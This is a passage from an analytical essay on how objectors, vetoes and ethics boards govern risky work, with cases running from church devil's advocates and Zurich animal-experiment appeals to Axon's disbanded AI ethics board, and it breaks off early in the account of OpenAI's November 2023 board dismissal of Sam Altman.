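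Even if the promoter's reduced role caused some of the increase, we can't tell from the numbers whether decisions got better or worse. The old promoter might have prevented false approvals, or caused false blocks by keeping out worthy candidates. Nobody can count either kind of error, because there is no independent test of who deserves to be a saint.

### An objector in military intelligence

Israel's military intelligence service created a devil's advocate unit after failing to anticipate the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. The unit challenges the service's own assessments and can send its criticism to senior leaders, who don't have to act on it. The service was surprised again when Hamas attacked on October 7, 2023.

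That failure doesn't prove that official objectors are useless, since nobody can observe how many mistakes the unit prevented over the previous 50 years. It also doesn't show what a better system would have needed. More power would not help an objector that misses a threat, but it might help a great deal when leaders dismiss a clear warning. Leaders have some reason to discount a unit that is supposed to challenge everything, because many of its warnings will turn out to be wrong.

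### Objections that leaders hear and objections that bind them

In the example with 100 invented projects, the moderate and the skeptic disagree only about the 20 amber projects, of which 2 are harmful and 18 are sound. To compare an objector with a veto holder, suppose the moderate makes the decisions but first has to hear the skeptic argue against each amber project. The arguments raise serious doubts about 3 of them, 1 harmful and 2 sound.

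The moderate now puts the chance of harm for those 3 projects at 33 percent, above the moderate's limit of 20 percent, and blocks them. One of the other 17 is harmful, a risk of about 6 percent, so the moderate approves them.

| Arrangement | Harmful projects approved | Sound projects blocked | Loss if true ratio is 4 | Loss if true ratio is 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate decides alone | 3 | 9 | 21 | 66 |
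| Moderate decides after hearing the skeptic | 2 | 11 | 19 | 49 |
| Skeptic has a veto | 1 | 27 | 31 | 46 |

The veto is better than hearing the skeptic when a false approval is more than 16 times as bad as a false block. If the true ratio is 4, hearing the skeptic gives the best result of the three. If it is 19, the veto is best, but hearing the skeptic provides most of the benefit.

The same debate would not change the skeptic's decisions. The skeptic's limit is 5 percent, so even the 17 projects that came through the debate well would still be too risky. The information is useful to the moderate because the moderate would act differently depending on the result. Only a more revealing debate or a better test would change what the skeptic does.

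These results depend on the moderate taking the objections seriously. If the moderate ignores half of the justified warnings and half of the mistaken ones, the average loss at a ratio of 19 rises from 49 to 57.5, and the veto is better at any ratio above about 11. If the moderate treats every objection as role-play, the result is the same as having no objector, and the veto is better above a ratio of 9. The case for a veto is therefore stronger at a company whose leaders routinely ignore criticism.

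The Church's old system was a way to make leaders listen to an objector without giving the objector the final say. The promoter had to be present, the supporters had to answer in writing, and other people judged the exchange. An AI company could give a skeptic similar rights by making a release invalid unless the skeptic had reviewed it and the project team had answered each objection.

A skeptic with a final veto both makes the accusation and decides whether it is justified, the same combination of roles that worried critics of medieval church judges. Giving the decision to someone else reduces that risk but leaves the skeptic dependent on that person. The pope could override the promoter in any case, and in 1983 a pope also rewrote the rules that had required the promoter to object.

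## Overseers who oppose the work itself: delay, deadlock and sabotage

An overseer with formal powers can use them to wear a project down without having to win an argument against it. For example, someone who thinks nobody should build AI for weapons could join a committee that reviews military AI and make sure that no team ever finishes a project, without voting against any of them.

### What counts as sabotage

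Sabotage means using oversight powers to defeat work that the overseer's mandate permits. For example, if an ethics board's charter allows any weapons project that meets a safety standard, a member who keeps safe projects from passing is sabotaging them. Rejecting those projects would be part of the member's job if the charter let the board reject weapons projects on principle. An open refusal on principle may also exceed the mandate, but leaders can at least see it and respond.

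*Administrative Sabotage*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, is about American officials who undermine the programs they run. It treats such sabotage as more destructive and more permanent than neglect of duty. The same is probably true of overseers, since a negligent one will still let some projects through by accident.

A saboteur can keep asking for information, with each request reasonable on its own, or raise the standard whenever a team meets it. A chair can leave a project off the agenda. Other members can withhold cooperation, for example by leaving files unread or missing a meeting that needs their attendance. Shinar's *Dissenting from Within* describes a similar range of tactics among public officials who resist the laws they administer, from open defiance to the way they interpret rules and set priorities. Shinar argues that the structures meant to make officials comply also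 help them resist. Similarly, an AI overseer can use the right to demand a safety test to delay a release.

### Telling sabotage from caution

An amber project in the earlier example has a 10 percent chance of harm. If a further test catches 80 percent of harmful projects and wrongly fails 10 percent of sound ones, a pass would cut the risk to about 2.4 percent, which is low enough for the skeptic. The opponent, whose limit is 1 percent, would want a second test, and another pass would cut the risk to about 0.5 percent.

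A saboteur could ask for the same two tests as the opponent, and outsiders couldn't tell the two apart. Outsiders could learn more from a demand for a third test, because only someone who thought a false approval was more than about 180 times as bad as a false block would still need one.

Repeated testing can also stop sound projects by chance. If each test wrongly fails a sound project 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the project has a 19 percent chance of failing at least one of two tests and a 65 percent chance of failing at least one of ten. An overseer who can keep ordering tests until one goes badly will usually get a respectable reason to veto even a sound project.

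A useful check is to ask the overseer, before the work starts, what evidence would win approval. A skeptic can answer that one passed test would be enough, and an opponent can ask for two. A saboteur who gives such an answer must later approve the work when it meets that standard or publicly go back on their word.

Asking overseers what would persuade them can miss saboteurs and cast suspicion on honest overseers. A saboteur might name a condition that nobody can meet, such as proof that a model will never cause harm, while an honest overseer might have no answer for a new kind of system. Honest overseers also change their requirements when a test uncovers an unexpected problem, so a new demand is more suspicious if nothing has happened to justify it. An overseer who openly says that nothing would persuade them is value-opposed but hasn't deceived anyone, and leaders then have to decide whether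 the mandate allows that kind of objection.

### Resistance from people who carry out the work

Engineers who think a project is a mistake can also slow it down by putting less effort into it. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar found in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009) that an organization can benefit from this kind of resistance.

In their model, a manager chooses between two projects and an employee carries out the choice. Only one project is right for the circumstances. The manager has private evidence about which one it is, but also has a favorite. The employee may have a different favorite, and decides how hard to work after hearing the order. A project succeeds only if it is the right one and the employee works hard.

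Suppose success is worth 0.8 units to each person if the project is their favorite and 0.4 if it isn't. Working hard loses the employee somewhere between 0 and 1 units, with every amount equally likely. The manager's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and it currently favors the project the manager likes less.

If the employee is known to share the manager's favorite, the manager does better to ignore the evidence:

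| Manager's order | Chance it is right | Chance the employee works hard | Chance of success | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the evidence | 70% | 28% | 19.6% | 0.078 |
| Order the favorite | 30% | 40% | 12% | 0.096 |

The 40 percent figure is for an employee who expects the manager to order the favorite regardless. The employee then learns nothing from the order, so he thinks the project has an even chance of being right and expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units from working hard on it.

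Now suppose the employee is equally likely to prefer either project, and the manager doesn't know which. On average the employee works hard 42 percent of the time, whichever project the manager orders. Following the evidence is now worth about 0.118 units to the manager and ignoring it about 0.101, so the manager follows it. Orders also become more credible, because the employee knows they reflect evidence. The overall success rate rises from 20 to 29 percent.

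This reduces motivation, because the employee dislikes the assigned project half the time. With these numbers, the gain outweighs the lost motivation if the manager's evidence is right more than about 58 percent of the time. At 55 percent, following the evidence would succeed in 18 percent of cases, slightly less often than a like-minded pair would by always pursuing their favorite project. If employees would never work hard on a project they disliked, the evidence would have to be right about 71 percent of the time.

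Opposition also helps less when it is predictable. In an earlier draft, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) found that a manager who knows which project the employee dislikes may avoid that project even when the evidence favors it. The draft cites a companion study in which American companies performed better when more of their top executives had joined before the chief executive did. Those executives were probably more independent, though the researchers acknowledge other possible explanations.

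The dissenter in this model is an employee who carries out projects, not an overseer who reviews them. Managers respond to the evidence because they need the employee's effort, whereas they need only permission from an overseer. An overseer who gives permission when the evidence is good creates a similar incentive, but one who will refuse whatever the evidence shows gives the manager no reason to choose better projects. The model therefore supports keeping skeptical engineers on a team more strongly than it supports giving a skeptic a veto.

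### Opponents on animal-experiment committees

Committees that review animal experiments often reserve seats for animal-protection groups, some of whose nominees would presumably like to end the experiments. Sweden has six regional committees, each with 14 members. According to *Approved Ambiguities* (Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues, 2025), the chair and vice chair are lawyers with experience as judges, six members are researchers or people who work with laboratory animals, and six are laypeople. Fewer than half of the laypeople are allowed to represent animal-welfare organizations, and the number is two according to Karolinska Institutet's *Research animal ethics committees*. The committees decide by vote, so two opponents cannot block an experiment by themselves.

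The committees do change many experiments. *The refining influence of ethics committees on animal experimentation in Sweden* (2003) found that they approved 18.1 percent of applications only after modifications between 1989 and 2000. Most of the changes were refinements, such as better housing or a different method of killing the animals. The scientists on the committees might have asked for the same changes, so it is hard to know how much influence the animal-welfare members had.

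Having opponents on a committee doesn't guarantee a careful review either. Jörgensen and colleagues examined a random sample of 44 animal research applications from 2020 and found that information about the harm to animals and the benefits of the research was often inadequate and sometimes missing. Their earlier pilot study found that committees had approved applications with similar gaps.

The Swiss canton of Zurich gives opponents more power. Its commission has up to 11 members, and animal-protection groups nominate three of them. The commission advises the canton's veterinary office, which needs good reasons to depart from the advice. If the office issues a permit, any three members can appeal, first within the cantonal government and then in court. Zurich is the only canton that allows this, according to Stoykova and Lüthi (2024), in *Professional Perspectives*. Schmid, Fischer and Egli,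 three members of the cantonal parliament who tried to abolish the right in 2018, pointed out that an appeal suspends the permit. Any three commission members therefore have something close to a veto until the appeal is over.

Over ten years, Swiss authorities formally refused fewer than one application for animal experiments for every 100 they approved, according to Rüttimann (2024) in *Problematische Aspekte der Zusammensetzung der kantonalen Tierversuchskommissionen*. Rüttimann, who spent six years on the Zurich commission, blames the makeup of the cantonal commissions, where members close to research can always outvote the animal-protection side. The authorities reply that discussions with researchers improve many applications, and that researchers often drop hopeless ones before submitting them. The low refusal rate is consistent with both explanations. Rüttimann finds the authorities'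 explanation unconvincing, because researchers naturally overrate their own work and an impartial body would sometimes disagree with them even after improvements.

The Zurich minority has rarely used its right to appeal. In a debate in the Kantonsrat Zürich, the cantonal parliament, a speaker for the committee that had studied the issue said that 11,000 decisions over 20 years had led to 12 appeals, six of them by a minority of the commission. That is about one minority appeal for every 1,800 decisions. Several of the known cases turned out differently:

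| Experiment | Who appealed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, permit issued in 2006 | The commission and six of its members | Health department revoked the permit in 2007; Supreme Court agreed in 2009 |
| Monkeys, permit issued in 2014 | Three members | Researchers won in 2017 |
| Zebra finches, two permits | Four members | Veterinary office withdrew the permits in 2018 |
| Zebra finches, appeal filed in 2019 | Three members | Court ruled against the experiment in 2022 |

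In the first case, two researchers wanted to implant recording equipment in four rhesus monkeys to study how the visual system learns. The monkeys would sit with their heads fixed in place for sessions of up to four hours, working for drops of juice, and would have no free access to water on those days. After obtaining three expert opinions, the commission recommended refusal, but the veterinary office issued a permit anyway. The commission and six members appealed, and the canton's health department revoked the permit. The researchers then lost in the cantonal administrative court and in the Federal Supreme Court (Bundesgericht's *Urteil vom 7. Oktober 2009* (2009)). The commission supported its three animal-protection members throughout, so they did not override everyone else.

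Scientific American's *Swiss Primate Legislation Could End Some Brain Research* reported that many scientists took the administrative court's ruling to mean that primate research had to benefit society within a permit's three-year term, which would rule out most basic research. The Supreme Court's decision was narrower. The University of Zurich says that it set no general policy and that the commission must still judge each application individually.

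The 2014 case shows how much delay a minority can cause even when it loses. The commission voted 7 to 4 for the experiment, and the veterinary office issued a permit in July (Verwaltungsgericht des Kantons Zürich, 2017). The three members nominated by animal-protection groups then appealed. The canton's administrative court ruled for the researchers in April 2017, almost three years after the permit. Forschung für Leben (2016), a group that campaigns for biomedical research, called the appeal irresponsible and feared that all monkey experiments would move abroad.

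That appeal is hard to call sabotage. The law gives three members the right to appeal, and the 7–4 vote means at least one member from outside the animal-protection group also opposed the experiment. KKT's *Argumentarium gegen die parlamentarische Initiative KR-Nr. 230/2018* (2020), a defense of the right by an association of animal-protection groups, claims that nobody has appealed merely to cause delay. KKT has an interest in that conclusion, but the small number of appeals supports it.

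In the later finch case, the commission's minority was right about the law, but the majority's decision would have stood without an appeal. The experiment involved brain surgery on more than 100 birds to study how they produce song. Stoykova and Lüthi explain that the authorities had counted possible benefits from a whole series of future studies but only the harm from this one. The court found that this made the experiment look better than it was.

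On appeal, opponents must also turn a moral objection into an argument a court can assess. In the finch case, the appellants argued that researchers could use wireless equipment instead of tethering the birds to cables. According to the University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?*, the court held that the appellants had only to make a plausible case that this would work and be easier on the birds. The researchers then had to refute it. A member who opposed animal research on principle and had no other argument would probably lose.

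KKT also argues that officials lean toward approval if only researchers can appeal, much as Leaver's model would predict. Giving the other side a right to appeal makes an unjustified approval risky for officials too, even if they rarely face such an appeal.

The attempt to abolish this right won little support. In October 2021 the parliamentary committee voted 14 to 1 to recommend that parliament reject the proposal, according to Kantonsrat Zürich's *Beschlüsse der Kommissionen* (2021). In the later debate, the committee's speaker said that neither the animal-protection groups nor the researchers wanted the right abolished. On this evidence, opponents who hold a minority of seats mostly get outvoted or settle for changes, and they block an experiment only when someone outside their group agrees with them.

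### A chairman who controlled the agenda

Gregory Jaczko, who chaired the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 2009 to 2012, could stop its review of the Yucca Mountain project without winning a vote. The Commission had to decide whether the Department of Energy could build a permanent store for nuclear waste under the mountain, which is in Nevada. Jaczko had earlier worked for Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who fought the project for years.

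The department applied for a license in 2008, and the law gave the Commission three years to decide or explain to Congress why it needed longer. The Obama administration then abandoned the project, and the department asked to withdraw its application. In 2010 a licensing board ruled that the department had no authority to withdraw it. The five commissioners had to vote on whether to uphold that ruling.

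At a June 2011 hearing, published as the House Energy Committee's *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012), Representative John Shimkus gave a timeline of the Commission's vote. Its rules allowed 10 business days for voting. One commissioner abstained in August 2010, leaving four votes and a possible tie. Chairman Jaczko voted in late August, retracted his vote within days and voted again on October 29. By the hearing, the Commission still hadn't issued a decision. Shimkus, a Republican, blamed Jaczko for failing to enforce the deadlines.

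In October 2010, Jaczko told staff to stop the technical review, relying on budget guidance that provided for closing the program. According to an Associated Press story in the Lincoln Daily News, the report that staff eventually released therefore left out their conclusions. Congressional aides who had read a draft, which Jaczko had not, said the Commission's experts had found the site safe.

The Commission's inspector general investigated for seven months. According to the American Nuclear Society's summary, the investigation found that Jaczko had the authority to give the budget instruction and the support of the Commission's general counsel, but "was not forthcoming with the other commissioners" about his plan to stop the work. NNBW's *Nuke chief hid information about Yucca* reported that the investigation also found Jaczko had strategically withheld information to steer decisions his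 way.

At the hearing, Shimkus accused Jaczko of "outright malfeasance". Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the inspector general had found no evidence of law-breaking. Waxman did think that the commissioners who felt misled had a legitimate concern. In December 2011 the Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2011) concluded that Jaczko's leadership had undermined both the commissioners and the staff.

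Jaczko (2011) said in *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko* that the inspector general had confirmed that his actions were lawful and that experienced people disagreed about the issue. He told the Associated Press that he had never expressed a personal view on Yucca Mountain and that everything he did was aimed at nuclear safety.

A federal appeals court took a harsher view of the Commission in August 2013, more than a year after Jaczko had left. The D.C. Circuit's *In Re* (2013), a case brought by Aiken County, South Carolina, and others, ordered the Commission to resume work on the application. The court said the Commission was "simply flouting the law", Power Magazine reported. Judge Arthur Randolph wrote separately that Jaczko had "orchestrated a systematic campaign of noncompliance". Judge Merrick Garland dissented.

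The inspector general and the court answered different questions. Jaczko could have had authority over the budget instruction even though the Commission as a whole had a legal duty to finish the review. Randolph spoke only for himself, not for the court, when he criticized Jaczko.

Still, Jaczko's conduct looks more like sabotage than caution. Someone who doubted that the site was safe would have had good reason to let the staff finish their review, because their findings might have supported a refusal. Once the review stopped, the site could not be approved, however strong the evidence for its safety.

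But the president who had made Jaczko chairman wanted to end the project, and the applicant no longer wanted the license. By the ally principle, Jaczko was a good choice for the administration. The mandate he obstructed came from Congress, which had required the Commission to consider the application on its merits.

His case also shows the limits of regulating only an overseer's veto. Jaczko had one of five votes, so he could not reject the license alone. His influence came from his control of the staff, the schedule and the information that reached his colleagues. A company could easily give the chair of an AI safety committee the same powers.

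### A refusal that lasted eight days

Vinay Prasad, a physician who had often criticized regulators for accepting weak evidence, led the part of the US Food and Drug Administration that reviews vaccines when the agency refused to begin a review of Moderna's new flu vaccine in early 2026. The agency sent Moderna a refusal-to-file letter, which is not a finding that a product is unsafe or ineffective.

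The FDA objected that Moderna had tested the vaccine in people aged 65 and over against a standard-dose flu vaccine, although high-dose vaccines are available for that age group (Drug Topics, 2026). A new vaccine that works better than the standard dose might still be worse than the high dose.

Moderna and the FDA settled the dispute within eight days of the letter, as BioSpace's *FDA Reverses Course on Moderna's mRNA Flu Shot Application, Promising August Decision* reported. Under the terms described in Pharmacy Times (2026), Moderna would seek full approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for older people, and would run another study in the older group once the vaccine was on sale. The FDA promised a decision by August 5.

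The FDA's outside advisers later concluded unanimously that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks for both age groups. In the main trial, 2.0 percent of people who received the new vaccine developed a confirmed flu-like illness, compared with 2.8 percent of those who received the standard one, according to AJMC's *FDA Advisory Committee Supports Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Review* (2026). The agency approved the vaccine in August on the agreed terms. HCPLive's *mFLUSIVA Receives FDA Approval for Influenza in Adults 50 and Older* (2026) reports that the approval for older people relied on a separate trial of 2,992 participants, which measured immune responses. The vaccine outperformed a high-dose vaccine in that trial, according to Drug Topics.

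In the FDA's defense, it had a specific scientific objection and accepted a specific remedy. The refusal delayed Moderna only briefly and led it to promise better evidence about the people most at risk from flu. An overseer trying to block the vaccine would have had little reason to settle so quickly.

The case against the FDA is that it could have raised the same objection while reviewing the application. Its quick reversal suggests that it didn't need to refuse the review, and a company deciding whether to develop another vaccine might worry that the next refusal will last longer. The refusal came from the agency, so it is weak evidence about Prasad's own motives.

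How fair the refusal was depends largely on what the FDA had told Moderna before the main trial, which enrolled 40,805 people. If the agency had clearly asked for a high-dose comparison in older people, Moderna took a known risk by leaving it out. If the agency had accepted the standard-dose comparison and objected only after seeing the application, it changed the requirement after Moderna had run the trial.

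## Ethics boards that companies disbanded or overrode

Between 2016 and 2019, Axon, Google and DeepMind each appointed outsiders to review its most sensitive work but gave them no legal power to block a product. All three groups were gone by the end of 2022. Because they could only advise, their failures are evidence about the limits of advice, not about whether vetoes work.

### Axon's board

Axon makes the Taser, an electric-shock weapon, and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an ethics board for AI products. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board's job was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products".

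Axon picked the first members, who came from technology, law, policing and civil rights. Those members suggested later ones, whom the board then approved. Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some members turned down the meeting fees or gave them to charity.

Axon promised to discuss any ethically risky product with the board before launching it and to explain how its algorithms worked. The board reported in 2019 that Axon had never refused a request for information. But the board could not enforce these promises.

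Axon invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, many of them likely opponents of its products, to join the board, but most declined, partly because members had to sign nondisclosure agreements. In April 2018, the month of the board's first meeting, about 40 civil rights groups wrote to the board that some products were unethical whatever the safeguards, above all live face recognition on body cameras. A lawyer from one of those groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, later served on the board.

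### Advice that Axon accepted

The board took up face recognition first, and in 2019 it concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of color. The board wanted much higher accuracy, and equal accuracy across groups, before it would consider whether such cameras could be ethical. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff.

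This advice was fairly easy for Axon to accept. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, and camera batteries could not yet support constant scanning. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, later recalled in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that police agencies wanted the feature, so Axon did give up some possible sales. But the board had objected to the technology in its state at the time, so Axon could return to it later.

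The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists the withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data as another example of the board's influence, but also says that Axon had rejected some of the board's advice.

### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to build a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's review of the idea, which took more than a year. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive, as an alternative to a gun when approaching someone would put officers in danger. Tasers had a range of 25 feet at most, so officers facing an armed person often used firearms instead.

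The board designed a pilot program before deciding whether to support it. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it complied with the rules. Elected legislators would have to authorize the program, and police would have to publish video of each incident. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, even with these safeguards.

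The four supporters thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The majority also took the possible benefit seriously, but doubted that police would follow the rules. The board had designed the pilot for an ideal police agency, and the United States has about 18,000 agencies. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of Florida, where police agencies employed almost 1,100 previously fired officers in an average year.

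Research on ordinary Tasers was inconclusive. One study found that Chicago police used force 10 percent more often after they got Tasers and used their guns no less often, although the number of incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials.

Wrongly blocking Axon's Taser-armed drones or wrongly approving them could have led to deaths. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that Axon estimated a drone could have replaced lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings, but did not share the analysis when asked. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, wrongly blocking the drones could eventually lead to more than 50 avoidable deaths a year. Wrongly approving them could lead police to use force more often and give armed drones to agencies that would misuse them.

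Blocking the pilot also meant giving up evidence that might have narrowed the disagreement. Judging by its reasoning, the majority might reply that success at an ideal agency would lead to sales to agencies that were far from ideal.

The majority wanted better accountability in policing before anyone deployed the technology. Axon could make face recognition more accurate but could not reform thousands of police departments, so this advice came close to a permanent refusal. Still, the board doesn't appear to have sabotaged the project, since it had planned from the start to design the best pilot it could and then vote on it, and the majority gave reasons that others could examine.

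### The announcement and the resignations

On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 21 people at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, less than three weeks after the board's vote, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Schools might keep the drones in their ceilings, and remote operators would fly them using the schools' cameras.

The board had never evaluated this use and had not yet explained to Axon why it opposed the much narrower pilot. Axon told the members about the announcement shortly before making it. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, told The Markup that he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting them.

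Nine of the twelve members resigned on June 6, and the board disbanded soon afterwards. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only". They had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time Axon had also broken its promise to consult them, and its plan relied on constant surveillance, which they had warned against for years.

A veto over the pilot might not have helped, because the school plan was a different project that Smith could still have announced. A delaying veto over new uses would have suited the dispute better, because the members were urging Axon not to rush and a delay would have given them time to examine the plan.

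### What Axon did next

Axon paused work on the drones within days of announcing them. Friedman and colleagues write that it did so in response to the resignations, but Al-Sibai, reporting for Futurism at the time, described the company as already pulling the plan when the members resigned. If that order is right, public criticism may have contributed as much to the pause as the resignations did. The MPR News headline, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), puts the two events at the same time.

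Axon did not abandon the idea after the pause. By January 2023 it was promoting armed drones at its own conference, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. But in September 2023, more than a year after the announcement, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the concept and had nothing for sale.

Axon has continued to invest in drones more generally. In November 2026 it agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio and become its only distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026).

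Axon replaced its ethics board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. An Axon executive vice president leads the council, though the company calls it independent. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* says the council looks at a limited number of early-stage products each year. The Markup could find no public reports from the council in 2023, but Axon has since published one covering that year.

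Axon kept its commitment on face recognition for more than three years after the board was gone. The board may not deserve all the credit, since the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested* notes that a public backlash helped push Axon and larger technology companies to stop selling face recognition to police.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a list of about 7,000 people. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) reports that the test involved up to 50 officers. The cameras did not alert officers to matches, and staff reviewed the results later at the station.

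Smith called the trial early-stage research rather than a product launch, and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. But Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should publish its evaluations. In 2019 the board had planned to revisit the question once the technology met the board's conditions, but the board no longer existed by 2025, and Axon decided for itself that the technology was ready for a trial.

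The board had also said that no place should adopt face recognition without an open, democratic process. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the Edmonton police's privacy assessment on the day the police announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that the commissioner believes the police needed approval first, which the police dispute.

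The review was still under way in April 2026, although the city's police commission had no objections, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* (2026) cited documents obtained by reporters, which showed that the system had suffered a "critical fault" and that the police might extend the trial.

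In October 2026, Axon announced a new body camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier ones (Axon, 2026). In the announcement, Axon credits the advisory council with helping it develop technology responsibly. The announcement does not mention face recognition, but the camera can run AI features that Axon adds later.

### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. The company chose eight outsiders to advise it on difficult questions about its AI principles, such as the use of face recognition. The council was due to meet four times that year. Google did not have to follow its advice.

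Google had looked for a range of views. The members included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to Gibbens's ties to the military. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

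Google canceled the council in early April, about a week after announcing it, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The council never met, so nobody learned whether its members could have worked together or improved a decision.

Schuett and colleagues cite the council as a sign that ethics boards are hard to design. In particular, choosing members for their different values can bring down a board before it reviews anything. Employees objected to this council because they thought some members held views that should disqualify them from giving ethical advice, not because members were skeptical of AI. An AI enthusiast could draw the same objection as easily as a skeptic.

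Axon's board also had members with very different backgrounds and drew protests when it began, yet it lasted four years, probably in part because Axon's critics were mostly outside the company. Google depends on its employees, so it could not as easily ignore a large protest by them.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, started a health unit in 2016. It built an app called Streams, which warned hospital staff when a patient might have a serious kidney problem. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind records on about 1.6 million patients, and critics worried about what a Google-owned company might do with them.

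In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid independent reviewers, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The reviewers could question staff, examine the unit's work, commission outside experts and publish their findings. They issued reports in 2017 and 2018. In 2018 they urged DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google.

DeepMind's review panel ended because of the company's relationship with Google. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and that a panel designed for a British health unit was unlikely to suit a global business. The reviewers had no power over the move, even though it brought the work closer to Google, which many critics distrusted, and DeepMind could disband the panel without disputing any of its findings.

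Schuett and colleagues note that DeepMind later had an Institutional Review Committee, which played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. So the company kept using ethical review, but not through that panel.

| | Axon's board | Google's council | DeepMind Health's reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Advise on AI products for police | Advise on applying Google's AI principles | Examine the health unit and publish findings |
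| Who appointed members | Axon, later with the board's approval | Google | DeepMind |
| Legal power to stop a product | None | None | None |
| Disputed decision | Developing Taser drones for schools | The choice of members | Moving the team to Google |
| Ending | Nine of twelve members resigned | Google canceled it | DeepMind closed it |
| Replacement | A council led by an Axon executive | A promise to seek other outside opinions | No similar panel announced at the time |

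In each case the company kept control of the board's future. A legal veto would have mattered most at Axon, where the members objected to a particular product. Google gave in to its staff before any product came up for review, and the important change at DeepMind was a reorganization, which a veto over products might not have covered. OpenAI's board of directors had legal power over its company, so it is a better test of whether such power holds up in a dispute.

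### Resignation as an informal veto

Advisers who cannot block a project can still resign in protest, and a company that fears the publicity might back down. The Axon case is the only proper test of this, because Acquisti's withdrawal from Google's council was part of a wider protest about its membership, and DeepMind's reviewers did not resign over a product.

The Axon resignations probably helped to stop work on the drones for a few months and may have made the company more cautious about selling them, but Axon did not abandon the idea. It followed the board's advice on face recognition for more than six years, although it had less to lose by doing so than by giving up the drones.

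Members who resign also lose whatever influence they had left. Suppose an advisory board persuades its company to drop one in four harmful projects and expects to see eight more. By staying, the board would prevent two of them. If resigning has a 50 percent chance of stopping the current project, and the company takes no useful advice afterwards, resigning prevents more harm only if the current project would do more than four times as much harm as a typical one. The project would have to be even more harmful than that if the company is likely to revive it later.

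An overseer with a veto can refuse a project and stay on to review the next one. When members left Axon's board, they also lost their access to the company's information. In 2019 the board could get anything it asked for, but by the time Axon tested face recognition in Edmonton, Friedman, a former member, had to ask the company for its evaluations through the press.

A protest also works better if members can explain it publicly. Axon's members had signed agreements not to reveal unannounced products, but they could discuss the drones because Smith had already discussed them publicly. Axon had also agreed to let the board publish a report on the pilot. If it had withdrawn that permission and developed the drones quietly, the members could still have resigned but could not have told the public why.

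## OpenAI: the board that dismissed its chief executive, and the safety bodies since

OpenAI's directors had the legal power that Axon's advisers lacked. In November 2023 they used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who got the job back less than five days later. OpenAI has since set up several bodies to review its models. In 2026 it held back a release, fired three safety researchers and brought outside evaluators into the company.

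### The board's legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors could earn a capped profit and had no vote on who ran the company. OpenAI warned them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because its mission came before profit.

The board had six directors in November 2023, and four votes were enough to remove the chief executive. Three directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired the board. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University.

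### The dismissal and the return

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did.

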